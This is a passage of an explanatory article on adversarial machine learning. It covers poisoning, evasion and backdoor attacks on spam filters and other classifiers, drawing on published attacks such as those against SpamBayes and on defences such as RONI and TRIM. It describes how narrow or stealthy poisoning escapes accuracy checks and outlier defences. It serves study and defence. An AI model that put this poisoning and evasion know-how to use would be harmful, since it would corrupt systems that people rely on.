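# Indiscriminate and targeted attacks on machine learning: how narrowly poisoning can be aimed and how widely evasion can reach

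## Two questions about attacks on learning systems

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. Because these systems take their rules from examples instead of from a programmer, they can adapt as the world changes, but outsiders can also influence them. The two main kinds of attack are poisoning, which tampers with the examples a system learns from, and evasion, which disguises the inputs it has to judge and leaves the system itself unchanged. The field developed around security software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. Both kinds range from attacks that change a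 system's decision on a single input to attacks that change its decisions on nearly all inputs.

### A filter that learns from mail

A spam filter starts from a training set of past messages, each labeled spam or legitimate. A learning algorithm uses these messages to produce a classifier, a function that takes a new message and returns a label. SpamBayes, a filter that several early studies attacked, scores each word based on how often it occurred in spam and in legitimate mail during training. It then combines the scores of all the words in a new message into one number. SpamBayes labels a message spam if the number is high, legitimate if it is low, and unsure if it is in between.

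Suppose a much simpler filter used only two quantities, the number of times "winner" and "invoice" each appear in a message. Every message would then be a point on a sheet of paper, and the classifier would be a line across the sheet, called the decision boundary, with spam on one side and legitimate mail on the other. A real filter also has a decision boundary, but nobody can draw it because the filter may use millions of quantities.

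Any boundary puts some messages on the wrong side. Security researchers treat the malicious class as the "positive" one, as doctors do with a disease. A false positive is therefore a legitimate message that the filter marks as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through.

A large mail service gets some of its training labels from the public. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, describe how Google's filter learned from users who pressed "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Users press these buttons only when the filter has made a mistake, and many hardly ever press them. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, a careless choice of training examples could label most of it as legitimate. Google used several heuristics to prevent this. This mislabeling can happen without an attacker because the training data depend on the behavior of strangers,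 though some of those strangers are spammers.

### Moving the boundary, or moving the message

In a poisoning attack, a spammer gets his own material into the training set so that the decision boundary moves in his favour when the filter retrains. Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried this on Gmail by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. An attacker may instead only be able to send messages, leaving the labelling to the user or the mail service, which limits what he can teach the filter.

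In an evasion attack, the spammer changes a message's wording or layout until it falls on the legitimate side of the classifier's boundary, which stays where it was. Bursztein gives the example of a spammer who added a section that Gmail did not display and filled it with the names of reputable websites.

Poisoning shifts the filter's boundary for everybody's mail, so a spammer who wants to affect one message has to limit the shift to that message. Evasion changes only the messages the spammer disguises, and to get a thousand of them through he has to find a disguise that works on all of them. Backdoor attacks combine the two methods. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves only when an input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger, and later puts that trigger into his inputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature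 that require control of both the training data and the later inputs.

### The taxonomy of 2006

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), which sorted attacks along three axes. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, software that watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. They used "attack" only for attacks on the learner and called the break-in itself an "intrusion", which for a mail filter would be the spam message.

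The first axis is influence. A causative attack, an older name for poisoning, alters the training process through the training data. An exploratory attack doesn't alter training, but probes the learner or analyses it offline. This category is slightly broader than evasion, since an attacker may probe a filter only to gain information.

The second axis is the type of security violation. An integrity attack produces false negatives, so intrusions pass as normal. An availability attack produces so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the system becomes useless in practice.

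The third axis is specificity. A targeted attack focuses on one point or a small set of points, while an indiscriminate attack has a looser goal covering a very general class of points, such as "any false negative". Barreno and colleagues called this axis "a continuous spectrum", with targeted and indiscriminate attacks at its ends.

Two options on each of three axes make eight combinations. The table gives the attacker's goal in each, as the 2006 paper has it.

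| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Get one specific intrusion accepted | Make the system unusable for one person or service |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Get at least one intrusion accepted | Make the learner unusable |
| Exploratory, targeted | Find an accepted intrusion among a few candidates | Find a set of points that the learner misclassifies |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Find any accepted intrusion | The same entry serves both rows |

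Four years later Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, supplied mail examples for all eight.

In a targeted causative integrity attack, the spammer has already written the message he wants to deliver. He first sends harmless mail that shares much of that message's vocabulary. If the filter trains on this mail as legitimate, it learns to treat those words as signs of legitimate mail. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain before the real message goes out, and words that strongly indicate spam are hard to make look legitimate this way. In the indiscriminate version, the spammer has many variants of his pitch and needs the filter to accept only one of them, no matter which.

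A causative availability attack corrupts a spam filter's training so that it blocks legitimate mail. A targeted attacker wants the filter to block one particular message, such as a customer's order to a competitor, while an indiscriminate attacker wants it to block legitimate mail in general. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless. Huang, Joseph and colleagues argue plausibly in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011) that a spammer could benefit from this, because a user whose filter blocks good mail is likely to switch it off and will then see the spam.

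Spammers routinely carry out exploratory integrity attacks. A targeted spammer wants to get one particular message past the filter and replaces the words that give it away with rarer synonyms. Heavy disguise makes the advertisement less effective at selling, which limits how far the spammer can change it. An indiscriminate spammer has no preferred message, so he tries changes on several campaigns and uses whatever gets through, though the volume of trials may expose him.

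The remaining category, exploratory availability, is the weakest part of the scheme. In the 2010 example, a spammer puts the victim's address on his mail as the sender, so that bounce notices, automatic holiday replies and angry answers flood the victim's inbox. The attack is targeted if the spammer wants to flood a particular inbox and indiscriminate if any of several will do. But the replies are not spam, so a filter that lets them through has made no mistake, and the flood is hardly an attack on the learner. Barreno and colleagues concede that such attacks on learning components are uncommon, and they suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service and cannot influence the training has better ways to do it.

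The eight examples also show that "indiscriminate" has two meanings. In the availability column it means broad damage, while in the integrity column it means that any single success will satisfy the attacker. The 2010 definition, under which an indiscriminate attack covers "a wide class of instances", would fit a spammer who wants all his messages to get through at once, but none of the examples describes one.

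### What the later versions changed

Barreno and colleagues kept the three axes in 2010 and made small repairs. Availability attacks now cause denial of service "usually via false positives", which separates them more cleanly from integrity attacks, and every axis became a spectrum, specificity above all. The larger addition was a formal game. The defender picks a learning algorithm H. The attacker picks a procedure for corrupting the training data X, or one for choosing the data E on which the classifier will have to work, or both. Training produces the classifier f = H(X). The defender then pays

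total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over all (x, y) in E,

where x is a message, y its true label, f(x) the filter's verdict, and C the price of that verdict. An exploratory attacker changes only E and has to take f as he finds it. A causative attacker also reaches X, and through X he changes f itself.

The cost function C represents how specific an attack is. It assigns high costs to a few messages when the attack is targeted and to many when it is indiscriminate.

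Huang and colleagues also kept the three axes and still treated specificity as a continuous spectrum, although they sorted attacks into the two groups "for simplicity". They returned to the 2006 wording on availability and added a third kind of security violation, privacy, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner. Vassilev and colleagues still sort attacks on predictive systems by integrity, availability and privacy. They have no separate axis for specificity, but some attack names still indicate it, such as "targeted poisoning", which affects "a few targeted samples".

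In all these versions, the three axes describe what an attacker wants to break but not what he wants to keep working. For ease of exposition, the 2010 paper assumes in its cost formula that any loss to the defender benefits the attacker by a similar amount. On that assumption, an attacker never minds collateral damage, meaning errors on inputs that he did not choose. But a poisoner who wants to go unnoticed does mind, since every extra error is a chance of discovery. The paper says that its arguments extend to other cost functions, so the game could accommodate him.

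### The two questions

Can an attacker poison a classifier so that it fails on a few chosen inputs but still works on everything else, and what does that take?

Can one evasion hide a whole class of malicious inputs, or does every input need a disguise of its own?

The first question matters to a defender because the usual safeguards measure overall performance. Bursztein advises mail services to compare each newly trained filter with its predecessor on the same traffic, and to release it only if it correctly classifies a "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages. These checks make sense against crude poisoning. But if the golden set has 10,000 messages, one changed verdict lowers the measured accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and if the spammer's message is new, the set does not contain it and the accuracy may not change at all. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed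 a more targeted test using known intrusions, variants of them and random points nearby, but the defender must still guess roughly where the attacker will aim.

It may also affect how an organisation should train its filter. In his thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) asked whether a filter that learns from one user's mail would be better at stopping attacks on that user, and one that learns from everybody's mail better at stopping indiscriminate attacks. He thought it likely but said he had no conclusive evidence.

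With evasion, the amount of work behind each success matters. A defender can make the search for a disguise slow and laborious by limiting how many messages anyone may test and giving little feedback on the results. The spammer must repeat that search for every message unless one disguise works for them all. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that where many organisations run the same classifier, an attacker who can test his intrusions on a public copy knows that the other copies will accept them too.

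## What "targeted" and "indiscriminate" mean, and how to measure them

Researchers use "targeted" and "indiscriminate" to describe at least three different properties of an attack: which inputs the attacker wants the classifier to get wrong, whether he needs all of those errors or any one of them, and which wrong label he wants. Two papers that report a "targeted attack" may therefore have measured different things.

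### Which inputs, and which wrong label

When a classifier has more than two labels, an attacker can aim for one particular wrong label or accept any wrong label. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced the term "error specificity" for this choice. The first kind of attack is error-specific and the second is error-generic. For example, an attacker who disguises a stop sign may care whether an image classifier takes it for a speed-limit sign or a tree. The choice doesn't arise with a spam filter, which has only two labels and so can get a message wrong in only one way.

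An attacker's choice of inputs is independent of the choice of wrong label. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls attacks "sample-specific" or "sample-generic" depending on the inputs they aim at. An attacker might want one particular stop sign read as a speed-limit sign, or as anything but a stop sign. The attacker might instead want every sign in town read as a speed-limit sign, or as many signs as possible misread.

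In work on images, "targeted" often refers only to the label the attacker wants the model to output. Vassilev and colleagues use the word this way for evasion in the NIST taxonomy, and the history they give suggests where the usage came from. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute evasive inputs. Biggio and colleagues had only two classes, malicious and benign, so they had no choice of wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier output a class they had chosen. In such an experiment the researcher already has the image, so the label is the main thing left to choose.

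*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) avoids using "targeted" for attacks that aim at a specific class, because the word already referred to the choice of inputs. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) calls attacks that aim at a specific label "label-targeted", which is much harder to misread. The NIST taxonomy uses "targeted" in both senses, for evasion that produces a chosen class and for poisoning that affects a few chosen samples.

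Some definitions also require the attack to leave the rest of the system working normally, a condition the 2006 axes left out. Biggio and Roli describe an integrity violation as one that evades detection "without compromising normal system operation", and Cinà and colleagues do the same. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) defines a targeted attack as one that forces specific outputs on selected inputs and leaves other predictions unaffected.

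### Aiming at a whole model

In model-targeted poisoning, as Hanneke and colleagues describe it, the attacker chooses a whole classifier and wants the learner to make the same predictions as that classifier.

Sosnin and colleagues write the attacker's objective as a function J(θ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For an indiscriminate attacker, J could count the errors on a test set. For a model-targeted attacker, J could measure how closely the trained model agrees with the one the attacker chose.

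An attack that aims to produce a chosen model can be narrow or broad. It is narrow if the chosen model differs from an honestly trained one only on a single company's mail, and as broad as possible if the model gets everything wrong. The attacker may be aiming for more than he needs, though, because he has committed to one particular filter when many others would also block that company's mail.

"Model poisoning", a category in the NIST taxonomy, sounds similar but refers to the attacker's means. The attacker controls the model's parameters directly, for example by supplying the model or taking part in its training, and may use that control for several different aims.

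### The categories in the NIST taxonomy

The table shows how Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the main attacks that change a classifier's predictions.

| Category | What defines it | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | The aim of degrading the whole model | Typically all |
| Targeted poisoning | The aim of changing chosen predictions | A small number of chosen samples |
| Backdoor poisoning | A trigger in the training data and in later inputs | Any input that contains the trigger |
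| Clean-label poisoning | The attacker cannot choose the labels of his examples | Depends on the aim |
| Model poisoning | The attacker controls the model's parameters | Depends on the aim |
| Evasion | The attacker alters inputs after training | The altered inputs |

Only availability and targeted poisoning are defined by how much of the model's behavior they affect. The other categories describe a method or a limit on the attacker, so they overlap with these two and with each other. For instance, a clean-label attack may degrade the whole model or change one prediction.

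Attacks of intermediate breadth fit this scheme badly. Vassilev and colleagues put subpopulation attacks under targeted poisoning, but in their glossary they define a targeted attack as one that affects a "small number" of samples, and a subpopulation attack reaches every member of a group, however large. They also write that backdoors affect "a small set of target samples", but an attacker can put a trigger into any number of inputs. They discuss universal perturbations, single changes that cause errors on many inputs, in a paragraph under evasion and don't give them a separate category.

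Other surveys divide the field differently. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts backdoors as a kind of targeted poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) has a scale for breadth alone, running from single-instance through single-pattern and single-class to broad-scope attacks. That scale is more useful for measuring how many inputs an attack affects, but its single-pattern level includes both patterns the attacker inserted and patterns the inputs already had. In the second case, the victims' ordinary inputs fail without anyone tampering with them.

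### Three goals for evasion

The question of whether any success will do matters most for evasion. Let M be the set of malicious messages a spammer would like to send, and let a be a disguise, meaning a change that leaves a message able to do its job. The spammer could have any of these goals:

1. Some malicious message gets through: there is an x in M and a disguise a such that f(a(x)) = legitimate.
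2. Every malicious message has some disguise that gets it through: for every x in M there is a disguise a such that f(a(x)) = legitimate.
3. One disguise gets every malicious message through: there is a disguise a such that for every x in M, f(a(x)) = legitimate.

Goals 2 and 3 differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". Suppose a spammer has three messages. The loan offer gets through only if he adds harmless text, the pill advertisement only if he misspells its key words, and the lottery notice only if he sends it as a picture. He has achieved goal 2 because each message has a disguise that works, but not goal 3, because no disguise works on more than one message.

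Achieving goal 3 also achieves goal 2, and achieving goal 2 also achieves goal 1, but not the other way around. Goal 2 may take a separate search for every message, while goals 1 and 3 each take a single discovery, though the one for goal 3 is far harder to make. In practice, researchers replace "every" with a percentage. If they search for a new disguise for each input and succeed on 95% of them, they have come close to goal 2 but learned little about goal 3.

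To prevent goal 1, the defender has to stop every disguise of every message. Preventing goal 3 only requires each disguise to fail on at least one message, so a lot of spam may still get through.

The indiscriminate goal of 2006, "any false negative", is goal 1, but the phrase is easy to misread because "any" can mean either "every" or "at least one". Barreno and colleagues meant that one false negative, whichever it is, is enough.

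Their discussion of defenses supports this reading. They proposed placing the decision boundary partly at random and recommended this particularly against targeted attacks, because those depend on how the model classifies one point or a few. A shift in the boundary does little harm to an attacker who will accept any false negative, since some other message may now get through. The shift would hurt an attacker who needed a single disguise to work on every message more than it would hurt a targeted attacker.

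Later wording made it easier to mistake "indiscriminate" for goal 3. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) restates the axis as a choice between a few specific samples and "a wider set of samples", which drops the point that one success is enough. Vassilev and colleagues use "indiscriminate" for poisoning that degrades a model on all samples. A reader who applies that sense to evasion will picture one disguise that hides every message, which is harder to achieve than a targeted attack. An indiscriminate attacker in the 2006 sense has an easier job than a targeted one, because he can choose whichever message is easiest to hide.

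### Target damage and collateral damage

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) give formulas that can replace most of this vocabulary for poisoning. The attacker picks a function F, where F(x) = 1 if he wants the model to get input x wrong and F(x) = 0 otherwise. The paper calls F a "filter function", a term unrelated to spam filters.

Let f be the classifier that the learning algorithm produces from the clean training data, and f′ the one it produces after the attacker has added his poison. Then

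target damage = P[f′(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1] − P[f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1]

collateral damage = P[f′(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0] − P[f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0]

where y is the true label and P is the probability over inputs that the classifier meets in use. The bar means "among": the first term is the poisoned classifier's error rate among the chosen inputs. Both quantities are rises in an error rate, so errors that the clean classifier would have made anyway don't count. A narrow attack has high target damage and collateral damage near zero.

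The definition of target damage counts any wrong label, but Jagielski and colleagues note that it is easy to adapt to an attacker who wants a specific one. They measure both kinds of damage on test data the attacker never had, because an attack might work on the examples the attacker used to build it and fail on new members of the same group.

The familiar kinds of poisoning then differ in which inputs count toward each kind of damage.

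| Attack | Inputs for target damage | Inputs for collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Instance-targeted poisoning | One input known in advance | All other inputs |
| Subpopulation attack | A group of similar inputs, including new ones | All inputs outside the group |
| Backdoor | Ordinary inputs with the trigger added | Ordinary inputs as they are |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | All inputs | None |

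For backdoors, Jagielski and colleagues use two separate distributions of inputs, because an input with the trigger added may never occur in normal traffic. A backdoor can therefore be hard to notice, since one that works as intended leaves the model's error on normal traffic unchanged.

A trained classifier either gets a single target input right or gets it wrong, and that one result is weak evidence of how vulnerable the learning algorithm is in general. Hanneke and colleagues therefore define adversarial risk as the probability, over a randomly drawn training set and test input, that an attacker can make the learner misclassify the input by replacing at most a fraction η of the training examples. The fraction η is the attacker's poisoning budget.

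The order of "for every" and "there is" matters here too. The attacker sees each test input before choosing the poison, so he can choose different poison for each one, as a spammer pursuing goal 2 can choose a different disguise for each message. An adversarial risk of 30% means that he could have succeeded on any one of 30% of inputs, but not necessarily on all of them with a single poisoned classifier. With the same budget, indiscriminate poisoning can't raise the error above the adversarial risk, because it uses one set of poison for all inputs.

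### A bank's mail in a busy filter

Suppose a filter classifies 100,000 messages a day, including 500 legitimate ones from one bank. An attacker poisons the filter so that it blocks the bank's mail. F marks those 500 messages, the target damage is 80 percentage points, and the collateral damage is zero. The bank's customers lose 400 more messages a day.

The rise in overall error is an average of the two kinds of damage, weighted by the share p of inputs that the attacker chose:

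rise in overall error = p × target damage + (1 − p) × collateral damage

Here p is 500/100,000, or 0.5%, so the overall error rate rises by 0.005 × 80 = 0.4 percentage points, for example from 1% to 1.4%. An attack that caused 0.4 points of collateral damage and no target damage would add about 400 errors across everyone else's mail and raise the overall rate by almost the same amount, so we can't distinguish the two cases from that rate alone.

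The defender may not notice the rise in errors. He doesn't know the true labels of all 100,000 messages, so he might have someone check a random sample of 1,000. He would expect about 10 errors before the attack and 14 after it, but such a count varies by about 3 in either direction by chance alone. Only about five messages in the sample would be from the bank.

Vassilev and colleagues write that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics because it degrades them so much. To catch a narrow attack, the defender has to measure the error within groups and compare it before and after retraining. If the old filter was wrong on 1% of the bank's messages and he checks 50 of them, he should expect no errors or perhaps one before the attack, and about 40 after it. He also needs an earlier filter he can trust, because the formulas refer to a classifier trained on clean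 data and he may no longer have one.

So the test takes little work for a defender who thinks to check the bank, but testing every group an attacker might choose is much harder. Suppose the defender describes each message by 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it has an attachment or comes from a new sender. For each attribute, a group can require a yes, require a no, or accept either, which makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible groups. Many would contain no messages, but far too many would remain to check by hand.

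Testing small groups also takes a lot of labeled mail. To find 50 messages sent to a group that receives five a day, a defender who samples at random would have to label about a million messages, or ten days' traffic. Even if he tests only the 800 groups defined by one or two attributes, he should expect about eight false alarms every time he retrains the filter if each test has a 1% chance of one.

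The attacker also doesn't have to define the target group by the defender's attributes. Jagielski and colleagues found some of their target groups by clustering inputs according to a neural network's internal representation of them, and such a group may not match any combination of those attributes. With a backdoor, no way of grouping ordinary mail will reveal the attack unless some of that mail happens to contain the trigger.

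## Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy

Whether narrow poisoning takes little effort depends on how much effort broad poisoning takes. An attacker who wants errors everywhere can always do some damage to even the best learning algorithm, and may do far more to a particular filter such as SpamBayes.

### What a share of the training data buys

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out in 1993 how much poison a learner can tolerate. Each training example is genuine with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the attacker supplies whatever he likes. He has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the learner. The learner has to produce a classifier that errs on less than a fraction ε of the spam and less than a fraction ε of the legitimate mail. For almost any class of models, no algorithm can guarantee this unless

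η < ε/(1 + ε).

A filter that must be 90% accurate can therefore tolerate at most about 9% poison.

The proof uses two unusual kinds of message, A and B. In one world A is spam and B is legitimate, and in the other it is the reverse. In both worlds, unusual messages make up a fraction ε of the spam and a fraction ε of the legitimate mail. In the first world, the attacker adds B messages to the spam examples and A messages to the legitimate ones. Genuine A messages now make up (1 − η)ε of the spam examples, and the added B messages make up η. When these two shares are equal, A and B appear equally often in each set of examples. An attacker in the second world can then produce exactly the same training data by adding the opposite messages, so no algorithm can distinguish the two worlds, however much data it gets. Any classifier it produces will be wrong in at least one of the worlds, on a fraction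 ε of the spam or of the legitimate mail. Solving η = (1 − η)ε for η gives the bound.

The bound also means that, on some problems, poisoning a fraction η of the training data can force an error of at least η/(1 − η), which is about 1% for η = 1%, 11% for 10% and 25% for 20%. Kearns and Li also showed that a learner can succeed whenever η is below ε/4, if it has enough data and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training examples, though finding that classifier may take impractically long. In the worst case, therefore, 1% of poison causes the best possible learner between one and four percentage points of error, and doubling the poison roughly doubles the error. To make such a learner wrong on half the mail, an attacker would need to control at least an eighth of the training data.

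The attacker in the proof causes errors only on A and B messages, so Barreno and colleagues listed the result under both targeted and indiscriminate attacks in 2010. He needs about one poisoned message for every genuine one he has to outvote, so attacking a small group takes few poisoned messages. An attacker who knows the exact test input in advance may need far fewer.

The attacker also has to choose his errors deliberately. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts this kind of tampering with random label flips. Many algorithms can be modified to learn to any desired accuracy from randomly flipped labels, as long as the flip rate stays below one half.

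### Two attacks on SpamBayes

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes two attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter that was far from the best possible learner. The dictionary attack was meant to spoil the filter for all legitimate mail, and the focused attack was meant to block one legitimate message that the attacker expected.

Both attackers could send messages with any text but had little control over the headers. Unlike the spammers who attacked Gmail, they could not supply false labels, because the victim always trained on their messages as spam. The test mail came from a public collection of 92,189 messages, which combined the internal mail of the energy company Enron with spam.

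SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of

s/(s + h),

where s is the share of spam training messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate ones. A score near 1 indicates spam. Suppose the training set has 500 messages of each kind, and a rare word appears in two legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. If ten poisoned messages containing the word join the spam, s rises to 10/510, or about 2%, while h stays at 0.4%, and the score jumps to 0.83. A word that was already in 300 messages of each kind hardly moves. (SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value, which softens the jump.) Much of what marks a message as legitimate is its rare words, so a few poisoned messages can do a lot of damage.

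Adding one word to the poison doesn't raise the score of any other word, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every word he can. An attacker who knows exactly which message is coming needs only the words in that message, and leaving out the rest narrows the attack. Nelson and colleagues treat the two attacks as the same method used with different amounts of knowledge.

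The table gives the results that Barreno and colleagues published in 2010. The inboxes held about 1,000 messages, and 1% of the training mail, or about ten messages, was poison. The percentages for the dictionary attacks refer to all legitimate mail, and those for the focused attacks refer to the target message. RONI, in the last column, is a defence.

| Attack | Marked legitimate | Marked unsure | Marked spam | Marked legitimate with RONI |
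|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 95% |
| Dictionary, English word list | 66% | 23% | 12% | 95% |
| Dictionary, words from online forums | 47% | 29% | 24% | 95% |
| Dictionary, every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 22% | 0% | 79% |
| Focused, 30% guessed | 30% | 65% | 5.2% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 71% | 23% | 19% |
| Focused, 90% guessed | 0% | 21% | 79% | 20% |
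| Focused, all guessed | 0% | 14% | 86% | 21% |

With the forum vocabulary, which includes slang and common misspellings, an attacker who controlled 1% of the messages could make the filter misfile 53% of legitimate mail, or 36% in the larger inboxes of 2008. Both figures are far above the one to four points that the best possible learner might lose. The percentage of messages somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the attacker's messages were very long. When he controlled 2% of a 10,000-message inbox, his 204 messages contained over six times as many words as all the genuine mail together. The filter caught more spam after the attack than before, since nearly everything now looked like spam.

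When the focused attacker could guess about a third of the words in his target message, he affected it more than the forum-word attacker affected the average message. He doesn't need to guess every word, because the spam scores of the words he includes rise sharply, while those of the words he leaves out fall only slightly. The omitted words' scores fall because his messages increase the total number of spam messages but not the number that contain those words.

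The published figures for the focused attack don't all agree. Nelson and colleagues report that 100 poisoned messages in an inbox of 5,000, with half the words guessed, misfiled the target 32% of the time, but Barreno's thesis gives nearly 100% for the same attack settings. Perhaps the lower figure counts only targets marked as spam and the higher one also counts those marked "unsure". The table shows a similar gap, with 23% marked as spam and 94% misfiled in all, but neither text confirms this explanation. Nelson and colleagues also describe 300 poisoned messages as 16% of a 5,000-message inbox, when they are 6%.

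### Defences that measure average harm

RONI stands for "reject on negative impact". Before accepting a new training message, the defender trains one small filter with the message and one without it, then compares them on a quiz set of labeled mail. If the message causes substantially more errors, the defender discards it.

RONI caught every dictionary attack message in the 2008 tests and in the larger tests of 2010. In 2008, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on a 50-message test set. The worst ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4, so a simple cutoff could separate the two. However, RONI also threw out about 3% of non-attack mail and made training take roughly a hundred times as long. It may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter needs to learn from.

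RONI mostly failed against focused attacks, because its quiz set contains other people's messages and a focused attack does little to those. It removed 7% of the poisoned messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when he knew them all. Even in the second case, the filter misfiled 79% of the targets. The better-informed attacker was easier to catch, probably because his longer list of words overlapped more with the quiz set. These removal rates are also the best available evidence on the focused attack's collateral damage, since the experiments measured the attack's effect only on the target. They suggest the damage was small but grew as the attacker included more of the target's words.

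Nelson and colleagues tried a second defence against the dictionary attack. Poison raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so they let the filter reset its cutoffs after each round of training. The filter then never marked legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the inbox, it labelled almost all the spam "unsure", so a user would still have had to sort the spam by hand.

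### Other models are harder to spoil

SpamBayes is unusually easy to poison because each word's score depends on a simple count. With a linear classifier, which draws a straight boundary between the classes, it matters how far apart the classes lie. If there is a wide gap, called the margin, poison has to drag the boundary across it before any genuine input changes sides. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* presents an efficient algorithm that tolerates a poisoning rate on the order of

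εγ√log(1/γ),

where γ is the width of the margin, while earlier efficient algorithms managed only about εγ. By either guarantee, a learner can accept nearly twice as much poison for the same error if the margin is twice as wide. When the margin is narrow, both fall well short of the limit of ε/(1 + ε), which ignores computing time.

An attacker who wants to do the most damage also has to work out which poison to use. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes an early attack on a common kind of classifier and assumes that the attacker knows the victim's training data. The paper says that this is generally unrealistic, but that the attacker could use similar data of his own instead.

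The calculation is even harder for a neural network, where each poisoned example affects what the model learns from all the others. The attacker would have to predict the result of a whole training run for every change he considers. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes its version of this problem as strongly NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it exactly. The paper instead approximates the solution by following only part of the training.

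An attacker can skip the calculation and flip labels at random. Khan and Abusager (2026) tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* on three simple models, each trained on 8,000 small images of either handwritten digits or clothing. Two were linear, and the third was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

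| Model and images | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| Linear support vector machine, digits | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| Random forest, digits | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression, clothing | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Linear support vector machine, clothing | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Random forest, clothing | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

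In most cases the model lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy for every 1% of labels flipped, and the random forest lost almost nothing. The small differences mean little, because half a point is ten of the 2,000 test images and the study used a single random seed. The results also don't show what a skilled attacker could do. There were ten classes, so even with 20% of the labels flipped, the correct label was still by far the most common for each kind of image.

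Khan and Abusager also planted backdoors in the same models. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the models gave the attacker's label to at least 96% of the test images carrying the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.7 points. At the same poisoning rate, a backdoor therefore gave the attacker almost complete control over one kind of input, while label flipping modestly lowered accuracy across all inputs. The comparison favors the backdoor because the attacker designed it to succeed but flipped labels at random.

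### Noticing the damage

Large, broad damage is easy to notice because almost any sample of inputs will include some that are affected. Suppose someone checks 20 legitimate messages after the dictionary attack that used forum vocabulary. An unpoisoned filter would misfile perhaps one of them, and the poisoned filter about ten. Users would probably complain before anyone ran the check. An attack that raises the error rate from 1% to 2% across all inputs is just as indiscriminate but much harder to notice.

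Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied an indiscriminate attacker who tries to stay hidden. Their models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan or the price of a house. The attacker maximizes

α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 1 he cares only about damage, and his poison tends to lie far from the genuine data. As α falls, the poison moves closer to the genuine data and does less harm, so he needs more of it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this can be a good trade. If the data come from thousands of sensors made by a few suppliers, one security flaw may open them all, and each additional sensor costs the attacker almost nothing.

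They tested three existing defences on four datasets. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model to the examples with the smallest errors and drops the rest, on the assumption that poisoned examples look extreme. In a small demonstration with poison close to the genuine data, TRIM discarded several genuine examples and none of the poisoned ones, and the resulting model was worse than one with no defence. Most of the defences failed in the same way on the real datasets when the attacker put nearly all the weight on stealth. Neural networks fared no better than linear models. The attacker knew the training data and the type of model but not which defence he faced.

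These results cast doubt on whether a defender can find indiscriminate poison by looking for strange training examples. The damage itself can still be detected, since Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured it as a higher error on clean test data. A defender could do the same with readings from sensors he trusts, but he might see nothing wrong if his test data come from the same compromised sensors as his training data.

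## How much poison it takes to change one chosen prediction

An attacker who wants to change one prediction can use all his poison on the few training examples that decide it. Suppose a spam filter learns from 10,000 labelled messages, 100 from each of 100 unrelated kinds. It marks every message of a kind as spam if most of its examples of that kind are labelled spam. All the labels are correct to begin with.

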